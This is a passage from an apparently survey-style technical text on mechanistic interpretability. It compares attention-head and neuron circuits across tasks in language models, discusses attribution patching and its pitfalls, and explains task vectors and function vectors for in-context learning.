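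The result may not generalize to other tasks or larger models. The researchers already knew that Colored Objects seemed to call for a similar strategy, so the 78 percent overlap can't be used to estimate the overlap between a typical pair of tasks. That would require larger-scale comparisons. The overlap also shrank in bigger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of GPT-2 XL's top heads for indirect objects still acted as movers or negative movers on Colored Objects, but other heads mattered more. A larger model seems to have many heads that can copy and to rely on different ones for different tasks, which is closer to having two similar mechanisms than to reusing one.

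### The same task in new wording

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small on prompts where it should fail. The circuit supposedly finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. The researchers started with a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, then inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle. Both names now occur twice, so finding the repeated name no longer determines the answer, but the model still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89 percent of the time.

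The circuit did better alone than the whole model did. On a version of the task with three Marys, the circuit favored the right name by 3.17 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with 1.23 for the full model. This was an artifact of the test, which replaced all activity outside the circuit with averages. The original circuit had a path to the duplicate-detecting heads only from the second "John", so in the test those heads received no information about the repeated "Mary". As with weight masks, a part that works in isolation may work for reasons that do not apply in the full network.

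Nainani and colleagues therefore traced two new circuits for the new prompts. Both used the same 26 heads as the original circuit. They kept all 110 of its connections and added 10 and 20 more, for overlaps of 92 and 85 percent. Most heads also kept their functions, though one inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names. The new circuits reproduced slightly under 80 percent of the model's preference for the right name, so they still miss some of the mechanism.

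Circuits can share heads that receive different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, including the *signals* that make each head attend where it does. A signal is what an earlier component writes along one of the few directions that a head reads. The circuits for identifying indirect objects fell into clusters. These clusters depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2, and on minor changes of wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which a list of shared heads would not reveal.

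### When the task changes and the facts do not

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts in a prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt states which of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C are present. One question asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and another whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. The researchers chose three attention heads and one later site in the residual stream, and measured the *influence* of each head i on each later site j:

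I = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 2δ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the responses at j to raising and lowering the output of head i by δ. These influences depended on the question in all five models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the first head's influence on the third was 0.011 when the question was about the path and 0.024 when it was about the direct arrow.

A second experiment gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B an instruction to read either fact 1 or fact 2. The researchers left the written instruction unchanged and added the average difference in activity between the two instructions to an early layer. Both models then answered according to the other instruction on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits changed none of 1,024 answers.

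They also measured how strongly each head's output changed when a fact changed. With "read fact 1" still in the prompt, the edit raised fact 2's share of the response by 79 and 97 percentage points in two of Gemma's heads, and by 69 and 92 points in two of Qwen's. This counts as a change of role if a head is described as outputting fact 1 in one task and fact 2 in another, but not if it is described as outputting whichever fact the task requires. The second description fits the adder that receives prices in one task and suitcase weights in another.

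Changes in a head's effect on later heads are harder to explain this way. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how one head's output affects a later head, separately with and without the edit. In Gemma, using the estimate for the current condition instead of the average of the two reduced prediction error by 53.6 percent, so the connection clearly depended on the task. In Qwen, the reduction was only 5.0 percent. The two tasks are very similar, and these results might not extend to less similar pairs.

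### One copying mechanism for 19 relations

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied errors that models make by copying from the prompt. For example, a model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt first says "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Earlier work had found attention heads that cause such errors and described these heads as largely specific to one kind of fact. Zheng and Shi tested this claim on 19 relations, such as country and capital, animal and category, and object and color.

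For each relation, they trained a mask over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, much as Csordás and colleagues had masked weights, to find the 80 heads whose removal best restored the preference for the right answer. They also searched for a single set of 80 heads across all relations. A recovery of 1 means that removing the heads exactly cancels the distracting sentence's effect, and a higher value means that it overcorrects.

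| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 80 found on all relations together | 1.464 |
| 80 found on the tested relation | 1.404 |
| 80 found on a family of similar relations | 1.306 |
| 80 from the family search, excluding the shared set | 0.959 |
| 80 that the single-relation searches rarely found | 0.082 |

The shared set thus worked about as well as sets made for each relation. Of its 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set, but 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the 80. The average overlap is better evidence, because a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the shared set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance.

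A set of heads worked best on its own relation but also helped on others. It improved the margin between the right answer and the distractor by 4.72 logits on its own relation, 3.16 on similar relations and 2.80 on dissimilar ones. Random heads did not help. Removing the shared set did not impair ordinary completion of facts: the correct answer was among the model's top three in 84.1 percent of cases, compared with 82.9 percent before. Removing a single-relation set lowered this figure to 78.5 percent on average. The shared heads therefore seem to copy from context without being essential for recalling facts. Results in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

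Removing 80 heads is a crude intervention, and the overshoot suggests that it does more than cancel the distraction. In a gentler test, the researchers replaced the heads' activity at the answer position with the same heads' activity from a prompt without the distracting sentence, which recovered 60 percent of the lost margin. Neither test shows what each of the 80 heads contributes.

Together with the mover heads, this is good evidence that language models reuse operations such as matching, copying and selecting from context. The evidence that they reuse more demanding operations is weaker. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in Pythia-410M that affected its answers when the counts of two symbols changed. They then gave the model 16 short reports in ordinary language and asked which of two states had more support.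 Disabling the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads might help weigh evidence, but both tests asked for "yes" or "no", so the heads might only push the answer toward one of these words.

### Features shared across languages

Features, like heads, can also be reused across tasks. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that occurs in response to something recognizable, such as a concept or a grammatical form. Researchers usually find features by training a second network to represent the model's activity with only a few patterns at a time. In 2025 Anthropic used features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. These features activated features for largeness, and other features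 then determined the language of the answer.

An intervention supported this account. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. They needed about six times the normal strength, however, so these features may be only part of the mechanism. The circuits also differed between prompts. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuits for all three. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

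Shared features do not seem to depend on English dominating the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even when no language dominated. A small set of features in the final layers controlled the output language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar pattern for grammar in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. In Gemma 2B, the output of one attention head encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, using the same activation direction in English and Spanish, and a few neurons in the last MLP blocks use this information.

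Other results show less sharing. Franco and colleagues found that indirect-object circuits in four languages reused many components, but that the signals between those components were often specific to a language. This need not contradict the other findings, because their study looked at what guides attention, and a model could represent a concept the same way across languages but use different cues to locate it in a sentence. *The Same but Different* found evidence of the same circuit for the same grammatical process in English and Chinese, but some of the models it compared were trained on only one language. Separate models cannot share parts, so similar circuits are not enough to establish reuse.

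Anthropic's researchers also found a case similar to the shared adder in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, when it predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it works out the year of a journal volume from its number. In the journal example, the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model uses at least some of the same arithmetic in several kinds of text. But the feature works like one entry in a memorized addition table, and the model combines it with a separate, rough estimate of the sum.

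## Comparing circuits across many tasks

The 78 percent overlap between two circuits in GPT-2 Medium came from a single pair of similar tasks. Exact patching is too slow for comparing many tasks because it needs a separate run of the model for every component and prompt. Two studies from 2026 used a fast estimate instead, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their tasks, since disabling another task's circuit does about as much harm as disabling the task's own. Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) found that models use largely separate neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning.

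### Attribution patching

Both studies start from *minimal pairs*, which are two prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate, for all components at once, the effect that activation patching would have:

attribution = (z − z′) × ∂L/∂z

Here z is the component's activity on the original prompt and z′ is its activity on the alternative. L measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer, for instance as the right answer's logit minus the other answer's. The gradient ∂L/∂z is the change in L per unit change in z. If a neuron's activity is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and L rises by 0.2 per unit of activity, the attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

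The estimate assumes that L changes in proportion to z, which is often wrong. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated scores of connections correlated only weakly with their exact effects (R² = 0.27). Li and Subramani used two refinements. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, and *relevance patching* (RelP) changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network.

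### Six tasks in small models

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the highest-scoring 10 percent of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit, S, consists of the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits.

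A circuit has high *consistency* if mostly the same parts recur from one example to the next. With Cᵢ as the circuit for example i, the measure is

consistency = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over all examples.

To test whether a circuit matters, the researchers set its activity to zero. Disabling many components harms a model whatever they do, so they also disabled a *size-matched control*, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. For specificity they used the gap

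gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B,

where D(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses when they disable task B's circuit. If addition loses 60 percentage points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without each of the others, the gap is 2 points.

| Units and method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
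| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Replacing activity with its average instead of zero gave similar results. Although the consistency of neurons is low, the recurring ones appear more often than chance would explain. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, but the average task circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,242 neurons that do.

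The gap for heads and blocks is small partly because the circuits contain most or all of the model's MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28. Disabling every MLP block should ruin almost any ability, so this ablation could hardly be specific to addition. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit contains about 22 of the 26 blocks, and two random sets of 22 have an expected overlap of 0.73. Such circuits also leave too few MLP blocks outside for the control to have the same mix of heads and blocks.

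RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, but its component circuits matter less to accuracy. Disabling them lowered accuracy more than disabling the controls did, but the difference was only 11 percent of the original accuracy, compared with 56 percent for EAP-IG. Specificity is hard to detect when disabling a circuit does little more damage than disabling a random set of components.

Some larger components are specific to one task, though. Li and Subramani compared the circuits in pairs and disabled only the parts of one circuit that the other lacked. Disabling the parts exclusive to addition removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. No other task's exclusive parts had such a selective effect.

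The exception among neuron circuits was indirect object identification, where disabling the circuit left accuracy unchanged. The known circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small consists of attention heads, which a search among MLP neurons cannot find. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling the 256 features that recurred across examples had no effect on accuracy, but disabling each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. Feature circuits were otherwise about as specific as neuron circuits and only somewhat more consistent.

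In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads seems to be mostly idle. Another directs 74 percent of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to the items relevant to the task: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the indirect-object task. This head is a plausible task-general component for fetching relevant items, but the only evidence is its attention pattern, and Li and Subramani did not disable it by itself.

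### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues compared only MLP neurons, in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted their 46 tasks into four domains by the brain network that humans are thought to use for each kind of task. Eight tasks concern language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. One language task changes "the key" to "the keys" so that the next verb must change from "is" to "are". One social reasoning task changes "won the competition" to "lost the competition" and asks how the person feels.

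The researchers kept only pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly. For each task, they summed each neuron's attribution at the last position before the answer over all examples and selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9 percent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent between tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps came close to recovering the four domains (0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

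They then ran the model on one task while disabling the top neurons for another. They disabled each neuron by setting its activation to the value it would have on the alternative prompt, rather than to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain whose neurons were replaced | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
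|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The large losses also depend on the type of ablation, because replacing the neurons' activity with activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, formal tasks lost 32.9 points within the domain under this replacement, but only 6.2 points when the same neurons were set to zero. Zeroing still produced a difference in the same direction, with losses across domains mostly below one point. So these neurons carry information that can determine the answer, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

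### Blocks that tasks share and neurons that they do not

Both studies found that different tasks mostly use different neurons. In Li and Subramani's models, neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 for any pair of tasks except the two ARC sets, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. This is consistent with their component-level result, because tasks can share a component without sharing neurons. For example, if arithmetic uses 100 of an MLP block's 10,000 neurons and grammar uses a different 100, the block belongs to both circuits, and disabling it harms both tasks. Han and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers but were largely different.

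The designs differ in several other ways:

| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2.6 to 4 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Six | 46, in four domains |
| Units selected | Top 10% for each example | Top 0.1% for each task |
| Positions scored | All | Last one only |
| Main ablation | Set to zero | Replace with activity from the alternative prompt |

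Specificity depends heavily on the share of neurons selected and is greatest among the few with the highest scores. When Li and Subramani enlarged their example circuits from 10 to 30 percent of neurons, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues found that widening the selection from 0.05 to 5 percent raised the loss within domains from 15 to 43 points, but also raised the loss across domains from 1.2 to 16.6.

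Adding up scores over examples also hides how consistently a neuron matters. A neuron that matters greatly in a few addition problems can outrank one that matters slightly in all of them, so Han and colleagues' set for a task may combine neurons that serve different examples. The 3.9 percent reported by Li and Subramani makes this likely. But the sets cannot consist only of neurons for special cases, because disabling one task's neurons harmed other tasks in the same domain.

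The choice of tasks affects the averages. Li and Subramani compare each task with all the others, including close relatives such as the other ARC set, which makes the gap smaller. Han and colleagues leave relatives out of their cross-domain comparison but include near-duplicates in their within-domain averages. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun ("this hat", "these hats"), and eight formal tasks are versions of addition and subtraction or multiplication and division. Some of the 12.9 percent therefore reflects sharing between versions of one task, which is weaker evidence of a common system for a whole domain.

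Model size could also matter, as Li and Subramani acknowledge, because a larger model has room for more separate circuits. But across Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap did not rise steadily with size. It was 3.5 in the models with 24 and 70 billion parameters and peaked at 5.9 in one with 32 billion. Running both pipelines on the same large model would settle how much of the difference comes from size.

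### How much overlap to expect

Tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Two random sets that each contain 0.1 percent of the neurons have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.001/1.999, or about 0.05 percent. The 3.0 percent overlap between domains is about 60 times as high. For two sets of 1,311 neurons, that is about 76 shared neurons, compared with about one expected by chance.

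Uniform chance is too weak a baseline here, because attribution favors neurons that can affect the next word from the last position, and these are concentrated in certain layers. If every task's top neurons were drawn at random from the same 1.7 percent of the network, the expected overlap would be 3.0 percent, even if the tasks had nothing in common except the need to produce an answer.

Selecting more neurons changes the comparison with chance:

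| Neurons selected | Expected from uniform chance | Different domains | Same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Overlap between domains rises as a percentage from the top row to the bottom row, but falls from 96 times chance to 4 times chance. Comparing overlap within domains to overlap between them is safer than comparing to chance, because neurons that help with any answer raise both overlaps. The ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap falls from 5.4 to 1.4.

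Tasks in the same domain may also overlap because their prompts use similar words. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39 for recovering the domains, half the score from neuron overlap. After they controlled for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still had higher overlap, but the effect was smaller with the best measure than with the other three (a standardized coefficient of 0.14, against 0.38 to 0.47).

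Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. It usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 2.7, against an average of 4.4 in the large models, and it fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. They conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks and does not come from the datasets. The results are reasonable evidence for this in the three reasoning domains, although GPT-2 Small is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models. The results do not rule out an effect of the datasets in the language tasks, where GPT-2 Small showed some of the same structure.

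### Overlap before and during training

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, looked for the origin of these patterns. They trained Pythia-410M from scratch twice. After every early training step, they ran attribution patching on 14 tasks of the kinds Han and colleagues used. For each task they selected the top 1 percent of neurons, or 983. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of one task's selected neurons that were also selected for the other. This share is about twice the Jaccard overlap when both measures are small.

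Before training, when the weights were random, the circuits for two tasks already overlapped by 15.3 percent. Both tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun, one with regular nouns and the other with irregular ones. The overlap is 15 times the 1 percent expected by uniform chance. Li and Li instead used a baseline of 4.2 percent, the average overlap between each of these tasks and a version with an adjective in the middle ("these bad dishes"). This reduces the ratio to 3.6. The baseline comes from only two pairs of closely related tasks, so it may not suit other comparisons, but it shows how much a comparison with uniform chance can exaggerate overlap.

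An untrained network has learned no grammar, so the initial overlap must come from the prompts and the architecture. Li and Li do not identify the mechanism. A likely contributor is that the first MLP block in Pythia processes each token before attention has added information from other positions. In the regular and irregular tasks, the last word before the answer is the determiner, which differs between the two prompts. First-layer neurons therefore respond differently to the two prompts, and they make up around 40 percent of the top neurons for both tasks. In the adjective version, both prompts end in the same adjective, and every first-layer neuron has an attribution of exactly zero. Inserting a random word in place of the adjective left the first-layer neurons in the set, which doesn't obviously fit this explanation. It would fit only if the random word differed between the two prompts.

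During training, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks rose mainly in two jumps. In one run, the jumps came at steps 19 and 80, and the second brought the overlap to between 53 and 61 percent after only about 170 million tokens. The other run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. However, the set of shared neurons kept changing. Of the 2,303 neurons that were ever in it, only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80.

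The jumps occurred only in language, the one domain in which the model was clearly learning. Four physical tasks, which it did not learn, overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains, apart from a brief rise in one pair. This agrees with the GPT-2 control. Han and colleagues had suggested that models keep different kinds of reasoning apart so that learning one does not damage another. Li and Li also argue that such interference cannot be the origin of the pattern, because part of the pattern appears before learning. But a model that never learned to reason about physics is a poor test of that suggestion, and an initial overlap between two grammar tasks does not explain why grammar and physics later separate.

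Li and Subramani tracked the consistency of larger components in OLMo-2-1B over about four trillion tokens of training, counting only components that appeared in the circuits for at least 95 percent of examples. For these components, by contrast, consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. For most of that time, the model was close to guessing on several tasks, so these circuits may not show how it solves them.

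### Circuits that can do each other's tasks

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares circuits for ten tasks in five models, using a method that does not depend on the circuits containing the same parts. Five tasks test *formal* competence, which is getting the form of language right, as in grammar and word endings. The other five test *functional* competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each circuit is a network of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks.

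The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with the functional circuits, as they should if models had a single language system. But the formal circuits did not overlap especially strongly with one another, which a single system should also produce.

The researchers also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, or how well one task's circuit performs another task. They kept the circuit for task A, replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from a corrupted prompt, and ran the model on task B. The formal and functional groups did separate by this measure, as circuits performed other tasks in their own group better than tasks in the other group.

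Both results can be true if the circuits share a few essential connections among many unimportant ones, or if a model has several interchangeable routes to the same result, as the double-addition networks did. Overlap counts every connection equally and treats equivalent routes as different, so low overlap is weak evidence that two tasks have no mechanism in common. Cross-task faithfulness can instead overstate what two tasks share. Testing the indirect-object circuit in isolation gave a similar overestimate, since the circuit outperformed the full model.

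Han and colleagues found more overlap among language tasks than Hanna and colleagues did, probably in part because Han and colleagues used neurons and included three versions of determiner–noun agreement.

### What minimal pairs leave out

If a component has the same activation on both prompts, z − z′ is zero, so its attribution is zero however much the model depends on it. Exact patching also misses such a component, because replacing an activation with an identical one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that deal with the two people, but not a component that makes the model answer with a country.

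A shared adder would still receive a score, because its activity depends on the numbers, but a component that turns the adder on whenever a prompt contains a sum would not. Similarly, minimal pairs could reveal a general planner through the plans that differ between two prompts, but could miss the parts that start or control the planning. The low overlap between domains is therefore weak evidence against shared components that start or control a computation.

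The pairs also determine which part of a task the circuit describes. For the ARC science questions, Li and Subramani's alternative prompt keeps the question and reorders the answers. Only the letter of the right answer changes, so the circuit mainly traces how the model connects an answer to its letter. The questions about colors use the same kind of pair, which may be why their RelP circuits overlap with the ARC circuits by 0.46 to 0.86, even though ARC needs scientific knowledge and the color questions need only the text of the prompt. In three of Han and colleagues' four logic tasks, the alternative prompt changes only the question, from which statement is right to which is wrong, so components that work out what follows from the premises may act the same way on both prompts.

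Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found shared components that this method might overlook. They gave models four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, rather than minimal pairs, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. They count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. Disabling 90 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.0072 percent of the total, reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, while disabling 90 random neurons had little effect.

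These *keystone neurons* are strongly active and vary relatively little, so their activity may differ only slightly between two similar prompts, and minimal pairs might miss them. Ji and colleagues did not test this, because they did not calculate attribution scores for these neurons. The small variation still matters, since replacing the neurons' activity with its average also reduced accuracy to zero. The neurons are necessary for every ability tested, but that does not make them a reasoning module. On one multiple-choice benchmark, guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so a score of zero suggests that the model could no longer produce a valid answer.

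Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, also did not use minimal pairs. They grouped neurons and prompts jointly, based on which neurons were most active on which prompts, but their method, like Filan and colleagues' clustering, puts each neuron in only one group.

### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of attribution method can affect the measured overlap between circuits more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same task in the same model, the two circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, had an average overlap of 0.56.

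Much of the 0.56 overlap probably reflects what EAP-IG tends to select, especially MLP blocks. With RelP, the overlap between different tasks was about 0.38. Neither figure can be used to estimate how much machinery the tasks share. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable, because both methods found that components were consistent and neurons were specific.

Exact patching would not remove all such disagreements, because its result depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that is active only if both A and B are. Restoring A alone in a run on the alternative prompt does nothing, because B is still inactive, but corrupting A alone in a run on the original prompt turns C off. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring A alone turns C on, and corrupting A alone does nothing. The spare routes in the double-addition networks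 were of this second kind.

Errors in the estimate may be correctable. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80 percent of the total error, and each component's error was similar on different sets of prompts. Measuring a few components exactly on some prompts could therefore improve the estimates on other prompts. Persistent errors are a particular problem for comparisons between tasks, because a component whose score is always too high can be included in every task's circuit and make the tasks look alike. A component whose score is always too low can also be left out of every circuit, even if every task uses it.

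## Function vectors and task vectors

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will probably answer "dirty". The model has to infer from two examples that the task is to produce opposites, then find the opposite of "clean". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from its prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2023 two groups found that a single vector (a list of numbers) inside the model can represent the task. When they inserted this vector into a run without examples, the model often did the task.

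### Replacing one activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model's early layers compress the examples, S, into a vector, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query, x:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the whole model, A(S) is the *task vector* that the early layers compute, and f is the work of the later layers. An ordinary run cannot test this division, because every layer can attend to both the examples and the query. The researchers therefore used two runs:

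1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →". Record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector, and it contains nothing about the real query.
2. Run the model on "clean →" alone. After layer L, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

The second run contains no examples, so the later layers can get information about the task only from the vector. Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the best choice of L, an intermediate layer, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or the vector, they reached only 10 to 20 percent.

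The vector can also override the examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the past tense and the researchers inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. When the examples showed picking the last item of a list and the researchers inserted the vector for picking the first, the model picked the first 78 percent of the time.

The same name has an older meaning. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues had called a difference between two sets of weights a task vector:

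τ = w_after − w_before

The vector τ = w_after − w_before is the change in a model's weights from further training on a task. Adding τ to the weights changes how the model handles every later prompt, whereas the vector that Hendel and colleagues extract is an activation that lasts for one run. Because τ records only what training changed, it cannot be used to determine how a fixed model infers a task from its prompt.

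### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry task information to the last position in the prompt. They first averaged the residual stream at that position over many prompts that gave examples of opposites, then added this average to runs without examples. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) then gave the right opposite 24.3 percent of the time. Selecting particular heads produced a stronger vector.

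For each task t, they ran 100 prompts with ten solved examples each and averaged the output of every head at the last token. Call this average ā(h, t) for head h. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. Finally they replaced one head's output with its average from the proper prompts and measured how far the right answer recovered:

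effect(h) = P(right answer, with h set to ā(h, t)) − P(right answer, with h unchanged)

If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.05 to 0.15, for example, the effect is 0.10. This is a form of activation patching called causal mediation analysis. The researchers averaged each head's effect over all tasks (18 in GPT-J) and kept the set H of heads with the largest averages. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

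v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the heads h in H.

The function vector v(t) was added to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The set of heads H contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest Llama 2 model. H is the same for every task, and only the heads' outputs differ.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals. It counts only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

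| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The averages combine very different results between tasks. Without examples, GPT-J's vector restored 83.2 percent of the answers for capital cities but only 19.7 percent for the past tense. Across 34 further tasks, the average without examples was 46.1 percent in GPT-J and 74.2 percent in Llama 2.

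### New contexts and sums of vectors

A function vector also works in text unlike the prompts it came from. Todd and colleagues inserted the vector for opposites while GPT-J completed the sentence 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', with various words in place of x. The share of completions that contained the opposite rose from 0.3 to 67.7 percent. The vector for English to French sometimes made the model go on to translate the rest of the sentence. When the prompt contained no examples, the vectors raised average accuracy across 20 other query formats from 6.2 to 40.0 percent.

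The researchers then tested whether vectors add up. From the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task copies the first item, another gives the capital of the first item, and a third copies the last item. Adding and subtracting their vectors should produce a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

Similar arithmetic on the rule inputs of recurrent networks had worked for some tasks and failed for others, and the results in GPT-J were just as mixed:

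| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| First letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capital cities, the combined vector did better than ten examples. The weights were the same in both cases, so GPT-J could do the task more often than its answers with ten examples suggested. At least part of its difficulty must have been working out which task to do.

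### A trigger for later layers

The function vector v for opposites cannot work by simply shifting each word's representation to that of its answer, so later layers must do something more complicated with it. If adding v turned "big" into "small" and also "small" into "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero.

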